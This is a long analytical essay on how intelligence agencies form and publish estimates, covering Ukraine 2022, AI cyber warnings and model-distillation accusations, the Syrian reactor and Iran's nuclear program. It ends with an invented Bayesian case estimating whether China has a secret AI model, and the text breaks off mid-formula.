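The forecast was right, but publishing it did not stop Putin from invading. If he had called the invasion off, the public would probably have treated the warning as another intelligence failure like Iraq. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a country plans to attack, and that publishing the plan would make it give up half the time. The chance of an attack is then 30%. If no attack comes, there is a 43% chance (30 ÷ 70) that the plan was real and the warning worked, but outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

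The campaign did more to prepare allies. Britain sent Ukraine about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January, and within days of the invasion Western governments froze most of Russia's central bank reserves held abroad. Few of those governments took the staged incidents seriously. Some of this would have happened without publication, because governments had received private briefings since November. Publication probably helped most with voters and journalists, who had no other access to the intelligence.

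The same agencies were badly wrong about how the war would go. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The DIA's director, Scott Berrier, admitted in March that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and had been mistaken. Analysts could count Russian tanks in satellite images, but how Ukrainians would react was what Butler called a mystery. Six months before the invasion, analysts had expected the Afghan government to last longer than it did, and that embarrassment may have made them too pessimistic about Ukraine. The agencies' accurate warning of the invasion gave readers reason to trust their forecast of the war more than it deserved.

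Success also seems to have lowered the standard of evidence for releasing intelligence. In April 2022 American officials told NBC News that, to pre-empt Moscow, they had released some claims on weak evidence, including one that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons. They might defend such a warning as a precaution, but Butler's first rule requires telling the public how weak the evidence is, and they had not done so.

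### Why some allies doubted the warning

On 3 February a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence of the fake video and reminded him of Iraq. Two weeks later Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, addressed the Security Council, as Powell had, and acknowledged that some people doubted American intelligence because of past mistakes. He said he had come to prevent a war rather than start one. The distinction was fair, but it did not make his evidence any stronger. He also described how he expected the invasion to unfold, which let listeners check his account within days.

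France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war and remembered the false claims used to justify it, but distrust was only part of the reason they doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. Their analysts saw the same troops as the Americans did and thought that conquering Ukraine would damage Russia so badly that Putin must be bluffing. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later conceded that the Americans had been right. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The French and German analysts had ruled out a decision because it looked foolish to them, as had the American officials who could see no reason for Saddam to hide his disarmament.

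Even an accurate public warning can harm the country it is meant to protect. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies warned business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that frontier AI would transform both hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

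They did not explain what would happen within those months. They expected models to exceed "current industry expectations", but did not describe those expectations, give a probability or cite evidence. Nobody could score such a forecast. They also named no country, company or model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* nevertheless told readers that the alliance had warned that AI "capable of crippling governments and businesses" was close, and cited unnamed officials in linking the warning to the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models. It also quoted Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who thought it quite possible that China had very good models in private. He may be right, but he offered no evidence. A reader could easily conclude that five governments had detected a secret Chinese advance.

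The agencies have a reasonable defence, because they were giving advice rather than publishing an estimate. They asked companies to install security updates faster, replace old systems and rehearse for a breach. If a company can prevent a £50 million loss by spending £1 million on these measures, they are worth it as long as the chance of that loss is above 2%. Leaders can act on a vague warning when the response is cheap and useful anyway, but the same warning would not justify attacking a data centre.

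### The accusations of copying

American officials have published more specific claims about the copying of US models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo on 23 April 2026 that the copying campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had already published a count of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so Kratsios may have been repeating the companies' evidence rather than adding to it. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the cable was partly meant to prepare for "potential follow-up and outreach", which is closer to advocacy than to assessment.

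The NSA, the FBI and CISA gave much more detail in their joint advisory of 8 September. They listed the American models that each company had targeted and the ways it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Other American companies could look for the same patterns in their own records. The agencies also wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They hedged this judgment properly and claimed only that Beijing knew, not that it gave the orders.

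Other parts of the advisory were less careful. CyberScoop quotes it as saying that copying forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. A count of suspicious accounts cannot support this claim or the House committees' similar finding. CyberScoop's own summary went further and described distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy, which is a claim about the state rather than the companies.

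The timing also invited suspicion. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the April memo came as Trump was preparing to visit Beijing. The September advisory came shortly before planned talks with President Xi Jinping. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to the Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026). Neither the timing nor the denial shows that the claims are false.

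Publication may not stop the copying either. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American plan announced in April would frighten Chinese laboratories. In September, the agencies described a continuing campaign, which fits Uren's prediction.

### Publishing a claim about an unreleased model

The Ukraine disclosures worked as warnings largely because other people could check them. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps, local people filmed trains carrying tanks, and the invasion confirmed the warnings less than three months after the first major release. Other people could not check a claim about a secret AI model in any of these ways.

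| Claim | How outsiders could check it | When they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Russia will invade Ukraine | Satellite photographs and videos of troops | Within weeks |
| Chinese companies copied American models | Account records held by American companies | As soon as an independent body sees the records |
| AI will transform hacking within months | No clear test | Never, as worded |
| A Chinese laboratory has a superior secret model | Tests of the model itself | Only if someone releases or obtains it |

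Sources would also be harder to protect. Thousands of Russian officers knew something about the invasion, so a disclosed detail did not point to one person. Perhaps a dozen people in an AI laboratory know the results of its latest training run, so publishing a test score could expose the spy who reported it. The government would be tempted to publish only its conclusion, which readers would have to take on trust, as they did Blair's claims about Iraq.

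A false claim would also go uncorrected over time. If the laboratory released a mediocre model, officials could reply that it was keeping the better one secret. If it released nothing, they could treat the silence as confirmation. Beijing could deny the claim, but it could not easily prove that no such model existed, just as Iraq could not easily prove that it had no banned weapons.

A government could still publish photographs of a data centre with a range for the number of chips inside, and let independent researchers challenge the figure. It could also publish its forecasts of the laboratory's next public model. Analysts could give the secret evidence to a legislative committee before publication, and the committee could later report whether the evidence supported the public wording. Chilcot recommended this kind of scrutiny after publication whenever a British government uses intelligence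 to justify a policy. For a claim that might justify an attack, the committee should see the evidence before publication, because a review that starts after the attack is too late to prevent a mistake.

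## How estimates of nuclear programs fared after the reforms

The closest tests of the reformed agencies are their estimates of secret nuclear programs, because presidents had those estimates while considering an attack. The agencies judged a Syrian building in 2007, Iran's weapons work later that year, and Iran's program again in 2025 and 2026. As far as public evidence shows, they did much better than on Iraq, but the effects of their estimates on presidents' decisions varied widely.

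### The building at al-Kibar

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed American officials dozens of photographs of a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. American analysts had suspected nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea for years. Around 2005 they had found the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was for. It had no visible cooling system or power lines, and a false roof and thin outer walls disguised its shape.

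The new photographs showed the inside of the building. According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), it held a reactor of a type that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to those in the satellite pictures to make sure that both showed the same building. A similar check had cast doubt on Curveball's account, but analysts had explained the result away.

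The agencies also gave two red teams opposite instructions, according to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. An outside expert with a security clearance had to make the case that the building was a reactor. He was not told where it stood, and within days he answered that it was a North Korean reactor. A group of senior CIA weapons analysts had to show that it was something else, and spent a week considering chemical weapons, rockets and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad's. The best alternative they found was a fake reactor that Assad wanted someone to bomb. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, said in a speech quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) that analysts had considered explanations including a power station and a water treatment plant and had listed the evidence against each one, which is the central step of analysis of competing hypotheses.

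Hayden gave Bush four judgments, each with its own confidence level.

| Judgment | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs of the inside |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear work for about ten years | High | A decade of reports on visits and purchases |
| North Korea helped to build this reactor | Medium | Its design, and North Koreans in the area |
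| The reactor is part of a weapons program | Low | No sign of the program's other parts |

A reactor like this one makes plutonium inside its fuel. To get a bomb, Syria would also have needed a warhead design and a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium chemically, but the agencies had found neither.

### What "low confidence" did

Bush turned Olmert down, saying he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Yet Hayden wrote in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) that he had told the president it was a weapons program. He and his analysts could think of no other use for the building, and they rated their confidence low only because they had little direct evidence of the rest of the program.

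In April 2008, officials had trouble explaining to reporters that the rating described how much evidence supported a judgment. One reporter asked whether they had told the Israelis that they had "low confidence it was for weapons", and an official replied that the rating did not mean they were less sure. On the same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The agencies would have seemed fairly sure to someone who read only the statement, but doubtful to someone who heard only the rating.

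Stating a likelihood would have prevented much of this confusion. The agencies could have written that the reactor was very likely part of a weapons program and then explained separately what they had not found. They also based their confidence level too narrowly on evidence. A confidence level is supposed to reflect reasoning as well, and the agencies had a good argument about the reactor's purpose because they had ruled out electricity and research.

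Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, asked in *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) why the failure to find a reprocessing plant had reassured anyone, when the agencies might not have known where it was. Bayes' rule supports his point. If the probability of a weapons program was 90% before the search, and the search had a 60% chance of missing a real program, finding no plant would lower the probability only to about 84%.

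Hayden may also have used the rating, a statement about evidence, to influence policy. In a passage that Lewis quotes, the journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden told others he had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike. Hayden denied that intelligence officers do such a thing. The four ratings, which officials at the 2008 briefing confirmed, are the same in either account.

The rating probably did not decide the matter. According to Ynetnews's summary of his memoirs, Bush also decided against a strike because he thought that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Zenko writes that Bush's main concern was the risk to American interests of attacking another Muslim country. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), by Abrams, Cohen, Edelman and other former officials who took part in the debate, recalls that Bush's advisers had few doubts about what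 the reactor was for and argued mainly over what to do about it. Bush's word "justify" suggests that the rating mattered mostly for what he could say in public, since after Iraq he would have had to defend an attack based on a judgment that his own agencies had labelled "low".

Israel had much the same evidence as the United States but made the opposite decision. It considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence, and its jets destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

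### What inspectors found in 2026

After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who confirmed in September 2026 that the building had been a reactor. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the inspectors had also verified about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Syria had made the fuel itself, in a plant that the American agencies could not identify in 2007. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the IAEA had linked another site to "planned reprocessing activities".

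These findings vindicate Lewis, since the agencies had missed things that existed. They also make the low-confidence judgment look correct. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor almost complete and very efficient at making material for weapons. But nobody has reported evidence of work on a warhead, and *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes an American research group as saying that the full scope of the reprocessing project was still unknown.

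The agencies identified the Syrian reactor, but late. Vice President Cheney had asked for years about North Korean nuclear officials travelling to Syria, and according to Abrams and colleagues, analysts had low confidence that the two countries were cooperating on nuclear work until the photographs arrived. Hayden maintained that analysts would soon have recognised the reactor without the photographs, once Syria laid cooling pipes to the Euphrates in the spring of 2007. Syria finished the pipes in early August, so a president who had waited until then would have had very little time to act before the reactor could start.

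### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. By the summer of 2007 they were drafting an update that reached the same conclusion, though Hayden recalled that they planned to lower their confidence to medium only because their information was getting old. Then new intelligence suggested that Iran had stopped designing a warhead. In the finished National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007.

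The estimate was among the first to go through the NIC's new check on sources, so the heads of the main collecting agencies had assessed its sources in writing. A text box explained the difference between likelihood and confidence. The New York Times reported at the time that a red team had considered whether Iran had planted the new information to deceive the Americans. In 2002, by contrast, analysts had suspected deception only when the evidence favoured Iraq.

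The most impressive thing about the estimate is that analysts gave up a settled, alarming view of a hostile country when the evidence changed, even though they had already drafted an update confirming it. They knew that this would make it harder for the United States to build a coalition against Iran's nuclear program. Critics saw the estimate as revenge for the blame that the agencies had taken over Iraq, and Hayden heard one of them call it "morally corrupt". He answered that the analysts had followed the data. Hayden was defending his own agency, but the draft supports his account. The analysts had planned to lower their confidence, but they still called Iran determined to get a bomb, which analysts seeking revenge would hardly have written.

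A better criticism concerned the wording. A bomb program has three large parts: making the nuclear material, building a missile to carry the warhead, and designing the warhead. Iran had stopped designing the warhead but was still enriching uranium openly and developing missiles. The agencies explained in a footnote that by "nuclear weapons program" they meant warhead work and secret enrichment, not the enrichment Iran had declared. But in the first sentence of the estimate, the agencies wrote only that Iran had halted its program, and newspapers printed that.

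A senior official admitted at the Syria briefing in April 2008 that this had been an "unfortunate choice of words". He said the agencies had written for expert readers and had not expected to publish the main judgments until the administration told them to. His explanation does not excuse the wording, since presidents also read these estimates and are not always experts. The estimate followed the new rules on sources, likelihood and confidence, but its most important sentence still misled people because the agencies had defined the key term in a footnote.

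### What later evidence showed about Iran

Later evidence has mostly supported the estimate on warhead design. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued until 2009. An archive that Israeli agents stole from Tehran in 2018 suggested that Iranian officials had planned to continue parts of the work under civilian cover. The word "halted" was therefore a little too strong, although the organised program seems to have ended when the agencies said it did. In June 2025 Grossi complained that Iran still had no credible explanation for man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, according to UN News (2025). The IAEA linked those sites to a program that ran until the early 2000s, which is consistent with a halt in 2003.

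The agencies did less well on secret enrichment. They thought Iran had probably not resumed it by mid-2007, but in September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Satellite photographs showed work there in 2006. The word "probably" had given readers some warning that the judgment could be wrong.

The estimate also tied President Bush's hands militarily, he wrote in his memoirs, because he could not explain attacking a country whose weapons program his own agencies called inactive. He had other reasons for caution, including the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

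### The strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, told Congress that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By June, according to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That would be enough for ten bombs if it were enriched further, to about 90%.

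Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Reporters reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, and he replied, "She's wrong." Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Gabbard's two statements are compatible, since one is about what Iran had decided and the other about what it could do. The March judgment would reassure a leader willing to tolerate an enriched stockpile as long as nobody turned it into a bomb, but not one who objected to the stockpile itself, even if the judgment was accurate. Trump could therefore have defended the strikes without claiming that his agencies were wrong. By claiming they were, he turned a disagreement about acceptable risk into a dispute about facts, and he published no evidence for his side.

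Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites, but the DIA first assessed, with low confidence, that they had set Iran back by only a few months. In August the defense secretary dismissed the DIA's director.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed Khamenei. The next day Trump said the attack was necessary to remove an "imminent nuclear threat". On 18 March the heads of the intelligence agencies appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee, and official accounts of Iran's program differed.

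| Document | Iran's nuclear work between the two attacks |
|---|---|
| Gabbard's written testimony | "No efforts" to rebuild enrichment |
| The published annual threat assessment | "Intending to try to recover" from the damage |
| Gabbard's spoken testimony | "Trying to recover" from the damage |

The third version appears in Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, and Foreign Policy quoted the second. The versions can be reconciled, but only just, because a country might clear rubble or make plans without rebuilding any centrifuges. But the difference between having no program, intending to have one and working on one matters greatly to a president considering an attack, and none of the versions included a likelihood or a confidence level. Gabbard told Senator Mark Warner that she had skipped part of her text because time was short. He accused her of omitting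 what contradicted the president. She later confirmed that the written text reflected the agencies' assessment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026).

When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the agencies had assessed that there was an imminent nuclear threat, she answered that "the only person who can determine" this is the president (Jacobson, 2026, *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*). Whether a danger is close enough to justify force is partly a legal and political question, which analysts should not settle. But it depends on facts that they can estimate, such as whether Iran had decided to build a bomb and how long it would need. Ossoff had asked about the agencies' assessment, which Gabbard could have given without judging the president's decision. Stephen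 Marrin, who teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University, told Jacobson that deciding how imminent a threat is was "absolutely" the agencies' responsibility.

The administration also justified the war on grounds other than nuclear weapons. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, wrote that Trump had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Israel had already decided to strike, and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces. CIA director John Ratcliffe testified that Iran "posed an immediate threat". He called its missile production alarming, and Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026) reports that he thought Iran was making missiles faster than the United States could make interceptors. He also said that Iran had not planned to give up its enriched uranium in the prewar talks.

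Ratcliffe's points are compatible with the written testimony, because Iran could build missiles and keep its uranium without enriching any more. They support the case for a preventive attack on a growing capability, but not Leavitt's claim that Iran was about to strike. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) noted that none of the witnesses confirmed that claim and senators from both parties had heard no evidence for it.

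Ratcliffe was less precise than Gabbard about missiles that could reach the United States. Senator Tom Cotton asked whether Iran might have one in as little as six months. Ratcliffe agreed that Iran would get there "if left unimpeded", but gave no date. Gabbard said that Iran had technology it could use to begin developing such a missile before 2035, if it tried to. Her statement at least made clear that this depended on Iran trying, but, like the Rumsfeld Commission, she did not say how likely that was.

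Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had resigned the day before the hearing. In a public letter he wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat" and that Israel had goaded Trump into the war. Ratcliffe told senators that he disagreed, and Cotton called Kent misguided. Kent had access to secret intelligence and gave up a senior post, so his view deserves some weight. But he was a political appointee whose centre dealt with terrorism rather than nuclear programs, and in 2025 he had asked analysts to rewrite their assessment of Tren de Aragua. The written testimony is better evidence of what the agencies thought.

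### Less knowledge after the attacks

The attacks have made Iran's nuclear program harder to estimate. Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA told its members in September 2026 that it had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that in November the agency was pressing for access to an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, but did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. American analysts were in a similar position after inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and they relied on suspicion where they lacked information.

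The attacks have not settled the dispute either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American analysts judged in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing exchanges of fire in early December.

### Estimates and decisions

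| Case | Main judgment | How it looks now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor, probably for weapons | Right about the reactor, and apparently about its purpose | Bush declined to attack; Israel attacked |
| Iran, 2007 | Weapons work halted in 2003 | Mostly right about warheads, doubtful about secret enrichment | Bush did not attack |
| Iran, March 2025 | Not building a weapon | No public evidence against it | Israel and the United States attacked |
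| Iran, 2026 | No effort to rebuild enrichment | Unverified | Israel and the United States went to war |

The agencies did not repeat the worst-case error of 2002 in any of these cases. They did not infer a bomb from an enriched stockpile, or an arsenal from a reactor. The presidents' responses, shown in the right-hand column, varied. Bush cited both of the 2007 judgments as reasons for holding back, while Trump rejected the 2025 judgment outright. It is uncertain whether the 2026 judgment preceded the war, because the written testimony dates from after the war began, and Gabbard and Ratcliffe would not discuss what they had told Trump beforehand.

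Bush's restraint may owe more to the failure on Iraq than to the reforms that followed it. He had fought a war over weapons that did not exist, and he could expect Congress and allies to ask for better evidence the next time. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* argues that this legacy was harmful, because the misuse of intelligence on Iraq had broken the normal link between intelligence and policy by the time Israel asked for help. By 2025 the memory of Iraq had faded, and a president who distrusted the agencies risked less by contradicting them.

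### Why these cases prove little about the reforms

It is unclear how much the reforms contributed to the better judgments. The DNI signed ICD 203 in June 2007, when the red teams on al-Kibar had already done most of their work. The analysts also had a simpler reason to be careful. They had been humiliated over Iraq and, as Zenko wrote, nobody wanted to be wrong again. The embarrassment and the new rules came at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated in these cases. If the improvement came mostly from embarrassment, it may fade as the people who remember the Iraq failure leave.

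The agencies also had better evidence than in 2002, when no one gave them dozens of photographs from inside an Iraqi weapons plant. Even before the reforms, they had done well on Libya, where they also had good sources. The public hears mainly about judgments that leaders disclosed or argued over, so a bad estimate of another country's program could still be secret.

Three correct judgments would be weak evidence that the reforms worked even without these problems. If unreformed agencies would get such a judgment right 70% of the time and reformed ones 90%, the chance of three successes in a row would be about 34% (0.7³) without the reforms and 73% (0.9³) with them. Three successes would then roughly double the odds that the reforms worked, raising a starting probability of 50% to 68%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the 2025 judgment on Iran's weapons work repeated the 2007 judgment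 and so isn't a separate success.

A fairer test would cover every judgment on a foreign weapons program since 2007, including those that never leaked. The NIC has the records to score them the way Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian forecasts, and the congressional intelligence committees could ask it to do so.

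## An estimate of a rival AI program taken through the reformed process

No government has published an estimate of a secret foreign AI program, so this section uses an invented case to show how the reforms would apply to one. In it, a president asks whether China has a secret AI program well ahead of its public models, and the National Intelligence Council drafts an answer under today's rules. Some of the evidence is real, but all the probabilities are illustrative.

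### Defining the question

The president's question is too loose to answer. Nearly every AI company has a model it has not yet released, so in one sense the answer is almost certainly yes. China's armed forces probably also run AI projects that they don't advertise, but those could be years behind DeepSeek. The drafters therefore narrow the question to whether any organisation in China has a working, unreleased model at least twelve months ahead of the best released Chinese model, judged by the recent pace of progress on a fixed set of tests.

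They choose twelve months because of how far China's public models lag American ones. Raschka measured a lag of about three months in December, while Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it may grow to as much as nine. If American laboratories hold back their own models for two months, a Chinese model six months ahead of China's public models could lead the best American model by a month or trail it by five. A model twelve months ahead would lead with either lag.

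A fixed definition makes it easy to spot changes in wording, such as Blair's in 2002 from chemical "agents" to "weapons". But a president could still remember only the words "secret program", as journalists remembered only "halted" from the 2007 estimate on Iran.

### Describing the sources

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, has suggested that such a program might be hidden in Beijing Military City, a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, he argued that the site's military purpose could disguise a huge data centre, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He acknowledged finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and thought the site probably did serve as a hardened command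 centre.

Suppose a friendly intelligence service also passes on reports from an engineer who says he has worked in the underground halls. Under the NIC's check on sources, the heads of the collecting agencies would have to state in writing that no American has questioned him and that the satellite photographs show digging but no computers. This would catch two of the failures in the Curveball case, where doubts about the source never reached Powell and the source's reports looked as if several others supported them.

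A fluent liar could still deceive analysts under the reformed process. Curveball impressed them with accurate technical detail, which a fabricator today can get from a chatbot. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise, and argues that human spies will therefore matter more. If so, agencies will rely more on human sources, the kind that misled them about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

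The drafters must also ask where the chips would come from. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power, more than enough for a secret project. But ordinary Chinese companies want smuggled chips too, and Epoch's total does not show that any of the chips went to a project underground in Beijing.

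### Considering other explanations

ICD 203 requires the drafters to assess plausible alternatives. Beijing Military City could be a command centre, a command centre with an ordinary military data centre inside, or the home of a secret frontier model. Digging, guards and a lake fit all three, so they should not change the odds. The odds would change if analysts found a dedicated power supply of several hundred megawatts or truckloads of chips, or if well-known researchers disappeared from public life. ODNI also tells analysts to list such indicators in the paper, so that readers know what would change the judgment.

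Webster noted that if the Communist Party were committed to a covert program, it "would seek to conceal any evidence". This is true, but the evidence would also be missing if there were no program. The Iraq analysts treated missing evidence as support for their conclusion. A requirement to consider alternatives should keep the drafters from doing the same, provided somebody on the team seriously considers the possibility that the site is empty.

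The Washington Times (2025) quoted Mike Kuiken of the US-China commission as saying of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and adding, "We should assume that at all times." This is reasonable for ordinary unreleased models, but analysts who applied it to a secret lead would set the probability at 100% before looking and could not lower it if their searches found nothing.

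### What a fruitless search is worth

Suppose the agencies now search and find nothing. Let *p* be the probability of a secret program before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would find the program if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

probability after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

With *p* at 20% and *d* at 30%, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the denominator is 0.14 + 0.8 = 0.94, which gives about 15%. If *d* is 90%, the result is about 2%.

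| Probability before the search | After a search with a 30% chance of success | After a search with a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |

A search that finds nothing always lowers the probability that its target exists, but a weak search lowers it only slightly. Two analysts who start with very different estimates will therefore still disagree widely after a weak search, without either having made a mistake.

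Nobody knows the real value of *d*, though researchers have studied what it depends on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably reveal unconcealed data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. They cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They write that if a government conceals a site, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million AI chips may be unaccounted for, which roughly limits how large a single hidden site could be.

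Power supplies are a useful but uncertain clue. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s, so a government might power a site without connecting it to the grid. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find even with inspections, satellite images and public records. China already has an underwater AI facility off Hainan, but it is hardly secret, since The Washington Times (2025) reported private investigators' findings about it.

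A program small enough to hide would need much better training methods to get a year ahead. The drafters could therefore split their 20% into a 10% chance of a large program and a 10% chance of a small one. The search would have a 90% chance of finding the large program if it existed, and a 30% chance of finding the small one. If the search finds nothing, the total falls to about 9%, and the small program accounts for seven-eighths of that. The agencies should therefore look next for a breakthrough in methods rather than for another large building.

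The assumption of no false alarms matters when a search finds something. If a weak search with a 30% chance of success also has a 10% chance of mistaking an ordinary site for a secret one, a positive result raises a 20% probability of a secret program only to 43%, which is still less than even.

### Writing the judgment

Suppose the drafters decide that their search was weak. They might write:

> It is very unlikely (about 15%) that any organisation in China has an unreleased model at least twelve months ahead of the best released Chinese model. We have low confidence in this judgment because our search would probably have missed a well-hidden program. Before the search, we assumed a probability of 20%. If a search with a 90% chance of finding such a model, if one existed, also found nothing, the figure would fall to about 2%.

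This wording avoids the most obvious error of 2002, which was stating a judgment as a fact. It also discloses the assumption that the rest of the estimate depends on, as ICD 203 requires. But the starting figure of 20% is a guess. Drafters who started with 40% would have ended with 32%, or "unlikely", and followed the standards equally well. Following the standards therefore doesn't show whether the guess is a good one.

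### Dissent and review

China specialists disagree about where such an estimate should start. CNAS described Beijing's approach to AGI as a messy mix, in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but may never become the main goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralised planning. An agency that preferred the second reading might start at 40% and dissent. The finished estimate would then have to give both figures and explain that the agencies agreed about the search but not about Chinese aims. In 2002, the phrase "most agencies believe" hid such differences.

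Jamestown's argument does not provide enough support for even the higher starting figure. A government can give AGI top priority and still be behind, so evidence about its aims should raise the probability of a secret lead only modestly.

Recording disagreements does not help if every agency makes the same assumption. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied Chinese alternatives to the large language models on which American companies concentrate. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes an institute set up in 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator", with the city of Wuhan as its test bed. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes a national effort to develop intelligence through machines that interact with their surroundings, and urges the United States to monitor such approaches more closely. If one of these approaches worked without an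 enormous data centre, a search for data centres would have almost no chance of finding it, so the estimate should stay at 20%. Agencies that all counted chips would share this blind spot, much as they all assumed in 2002 that Saddam was hiding something.

The last safeguard is review. A reviewer could check the arithmetic behind the 15% in a minute, and could also check that later papers repeat the condition attached to it. A DIA analyst whose manager insisted on 40% could complain to ODNI's ombuds if the DIA's own procedures failed or would not keep the complaint confidential, as ICD 203 allows. These checks can catch a broken rule, but they can't establish whether China has the model, so they would not catch an honest estimate that was wrong.

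### When a 15% chance favours an attack

A president who receives the estimate may ask whether 15% is enough to act on. Let *C* be the cost of attacking a country that turns out to have no such program. Let *L* be the loss that an attack would avert if the program did exist, after subtracting what the attack itself would cost. If the probability of a program is *q*, an attack has an expected benefit of *qL* and an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*. The benefit is larger when

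*q* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

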